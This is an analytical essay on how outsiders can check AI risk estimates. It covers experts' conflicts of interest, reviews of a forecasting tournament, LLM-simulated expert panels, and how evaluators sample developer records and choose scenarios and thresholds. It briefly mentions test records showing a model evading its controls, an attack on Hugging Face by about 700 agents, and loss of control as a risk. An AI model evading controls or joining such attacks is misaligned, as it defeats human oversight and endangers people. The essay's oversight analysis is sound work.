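Most people who know enough about AI to check a risk estimate have a stake in the answer. Employees who own shares in an AI company have the same reasons as the company to call its products safe or powerful. A foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety would look foolish if the danger turned out to be negligible, and the researchers it pays would need other work. A critic who has built an audience by calling the danger hype would be embarrassed to change her mind.

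These interests don't determine what people think. LeCun and Amodei both lead AI companies, yet only Amodei is alarmed. But interests do affect how much we can learn from a statement, and the effect depends on what the person says.

A company's safety researcher might call a system safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. Her reassurance would then be only 1.5-to-1 evidence of safety. Her warning would be 4-to-1 evidence of danger, because she would give it 40% of the time if the system were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. A warning that goes against her interests is therefore stronger evidence than her reassurance. If alarm were good for business and she would call a safe system dangerous 30% of the time, her warning would be only about 1.3-to-1 evidence of danger.

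The same reasoning applies to critics. If someone who has spent years dismissing the danger says a new system worries her, her statement is more informative than another dismissal would be. In the dispute over Rasmussen's reactor study, the more reassuring reviews came from the electricity industry's research institute. They may have been right, but readers would have learned more if an opponent of nuclear power had reached the same conclusion.

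### The Unjournal's reviewers

Two outside reviewers have evaluated FRI's tournament report. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research independently of journals, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) three days later. It didn't name either reviewer.

The Unjournal afterwards asked the AI model Claude to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the changes in the 2025 journal version. The resulting document, *Deep Analysis*, is a weak source because nobody has verified it and it seems to mix the reviewers' criticisms with questions The Unjournal had asked them to consider. *Deep Analysis* lists as criticisms that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly and that FRI hadn't estimated how far the forecasts depended on one another. It concludes that the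 journal version fixed neither problem.

If the reviewers did make these criticisms, they found the same fault as in the statistician's margin of error. FRI's intervals show roughly how much the median might have changed if FRI had recruited different people of the same kind. They don't measure how far the opinion of that kind of person is from the truth. A reader could easily take a narrow interval around 3% to mean that the risk is close to 3%.

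According to the same comparison, the journal version does say more about anonymity. It concedes that not keeping participants anonymous throughout may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds in private. Anonymity might well have brought the two sides closer together, and it would have stopped people from deferring to famous names. But the more forecasters persuade one another, the less independent their final answers are. A checker looking for independent estimates would do better to use those from the first stage of the tournament, when participants forecast alone, although they all had the same list of earlier estimates.

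Reviewers like these can find a miscalculated interval or a badly chosen sample. They had no more information than FRI about whether AI will kill anyone, so even a favourable review would have endorsed the study, not the 3% estimate.

### Experts simulated by AI

A language model might seem able to supply as many substitutes as needed if human experts are scarce and have too much in common. Murray and colleagues gave a model detailed biographies of imaginary cybersecurity specialists, to make its answers vary more, and asked it to answer as each of them. In tests, the estimates rose when attackers had more capable AI, and changed sensibly with the attackers' skill and the target's defences. The model's estimates also closely tracked those from one of two groups of human experts.

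*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. They also varied less from one profile to another. This could be because the simulated experts had good reason to agree, or because a single model was giving much the same answer under different names. Oddly, the simulated experts' answers sometimes implied that a more capable AI was less dangerous, while the human experts' answers implied that the risk rose steadily as the AI could solve harder tasks.

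In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the match was looser. The paper compares panels of five simulated experts, who answered in two rounds, with two human panels that had estimated how much AI would help people develop malicious software. One simulated panel, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, typically differed from the first human panel by 12.8 percentage points and tended to give higher risks, though it ranked the tasks in the same order. Few human studies are suitable for such a comparison. The study must have appeared after the model's training data ends, or the model may already have read the answers.

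These comparisons measure how well a model imitates experts, which is much more useful for replacing experts cheaply than for checking them. If the simulated panel agrees with the human one, the model may have learned the same mistakes from the same books and articles. If the panels disagree, nobody knows which one to believe.

Such a panel might add little. Under the formula for correlated errors, five simulated experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 independent experts. Running the model a thousand more times would measure its opinion very precisely, but would not make that opinion more likely to be right. If a human panel and a simulated one are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two cuts the variance of the error by 10%, whereas adding an equally accurate, independent panel instead would cut it by half.

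Switching between models probably helps somewhat, but models from different companies are trained on much the same public text. In Kauk's survey, the models' answers were far closer to one another than the human researchers' answers were.

A simulated panel could still be worth having for reasons other than agreement. It can answer the same question in twenty wordings without remembering its earlier answers, which no human can do. A modeller could also use it to look for gaps in an argument, since a good objection is useful wherever it comes from. To test the panel's probabilities, though, she would need to compare them with events that happened after its training ended.

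### What an outside evaluator checks

Companies that build AI systems also judge how dangerous those systems are, and outsiders can check that judgment in different ways. Suppose a developer estimates that there is less than a 0.1% chance per year that its model will help someone kill more than 1,000 people, because the model failed most of a set of laboratory tasks. One evaluator might check the evidence by repeating the tests. Another might check the reasoning by asking whether a model that fails those tasks could still help a murderer in other ways. A third might make her own estimate of the risk without starting from the developer's. Any of them could truthfully say that an outsider had reviewed the risk assessment.

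Most outside work on AI systems so far has concerned evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's simulation with GPT-6 Astra produced new evidence instead of relying on OpenAI's, but someone still has to infer the chance of real harm from it. The outside investigators who reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face counted about 700 agents. That count makes it harder to describe the attack as the work of a few stray agents, but the investigators would need further assumptions to say how likely a worse attack is.

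What the evaluator tested also matters. Jackson and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which includes the tools, software and interfaces around the model. An evaluator who tests only the model and finds that it can't carry out an attack has not checked what it could do with a web browser and copies of itself to work with.

An evaluator who relies on the developer's records also needs to control which ones she sees. If five of a developer's 50 test records show the model evading its controls, and the evaluator picks ten records at random, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the developer picks the ten, it can leave out all five without falsifying anything.

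A reviewer who worked inside an AI company, with access to its systems and meetings, could see far more and might notice a dangerous result that never reached a written report. But she would also hear the company's explanations every day from colleagues she liked, and might come to share its assumptions. If the company pays her, she has a reason to want her contract renewed. Because her judgment would become less independent, it would make sense for a second reviewer who has never worked there to read her findings.

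That arrangement requires the company to share its information with more people, which can be dangerous. A complete model of how someone might use AI to make a pathogen could help someone who wanted to make one. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. But then only a few people can check the most sensitive estimates, and they are likely to know one another.

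Current rules cover testing in more detail than estimates. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are complying with the AI Act, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that specialists haven't agreed on what that means. As published in July 2025, the Code also commits signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the extent to which outsiders were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to involve any. An evaluator could satisfy either set of rules without forming her own opinion of how large the risk is.

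### Accepting the developer's question

A fully independent evaluator can still accept the developer's framing of the risk. Suppose the developer in the earlier example considers only the danger that a novice will use its model to make a pathogen. It puts the risk at 0.1% a year, and its limit is 1%. An evaluator with no stake in the company runs her own tests, builds her own risk model and gets 0.12%, which confirms the developer's estimate. But neither of them considered trained biologists, who pose a risk of 0.8%, or a loss of control, which adds 0.5%. If the three dangers are independent, the total risk is 1.4%, which exceeds the developer's limit.

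She could have checked the choice of scenarios by writing her own list before she saw the developer's. The overlap between the two lists would then give a rough idea of how many scenarios both had missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. If the developer lists 20 scenarios and she lists 15, and ten are on both lists, she has found half of the developer's scenarios. If she has also found half of all scenarios, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing.

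This works only if the two of them think independently. An evaluator who trained with the developer's staff might have 14 of her 15 scenarios in common with them. The estimated total would then be just over 21, the two lists would contain 21, and it would look as though nothing was missing. (Scenarios are also harder to count than fish, since one person's single scenario may be another's three.)

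A more systematic search could help her think of dangers that nobody had mentioned. In Wisakanto's method, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor goes through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, she asks what harm could follow if the system were good at something, and what harm if it were bad at it. She also works backwards from each kind of harm to whatever could produce it. Two assessors who use the same checklist will both miss what it leaves out, but at least the developer didn't choose those omissions.

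Evaluators also learn from their own field what counts as a risk. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, and leave out job losses and biased algorithms. That limit is sensible for one paper, but if every evaluator worked within it, probably nobody would assess the slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

The threshold is harder to check, because it depends on values as well as evidence. The treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat certain dangers as intolerable instead of setting a maximum probability for them. Someone who saw a particular AI system that way wouldn't care whether its risk was 0.1% or 0.12%, and no test could prove her wrong. Legislators can make part of the decision for developers, as California's did when they defined a catastrophe in SB 53. But the law doesn't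 specify how likely such a catastrophe has to be before a developer must hold back a system, so the developer still decides that.

An evaluator who doesn't want to endorse the developer's threshold can report the risk at several thresholds. She might find a 3% chance of at least 50 deaths, a 0.1% chance of at least 1,000 and a 0.001% chance of at least a million. These are points on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended in 1981. The developer could no longer make its system look acceptable by choosing which point to publish, and a reader who thinks 50 deaths are too many could see that she needs the 3% figure, not the 0.1%.
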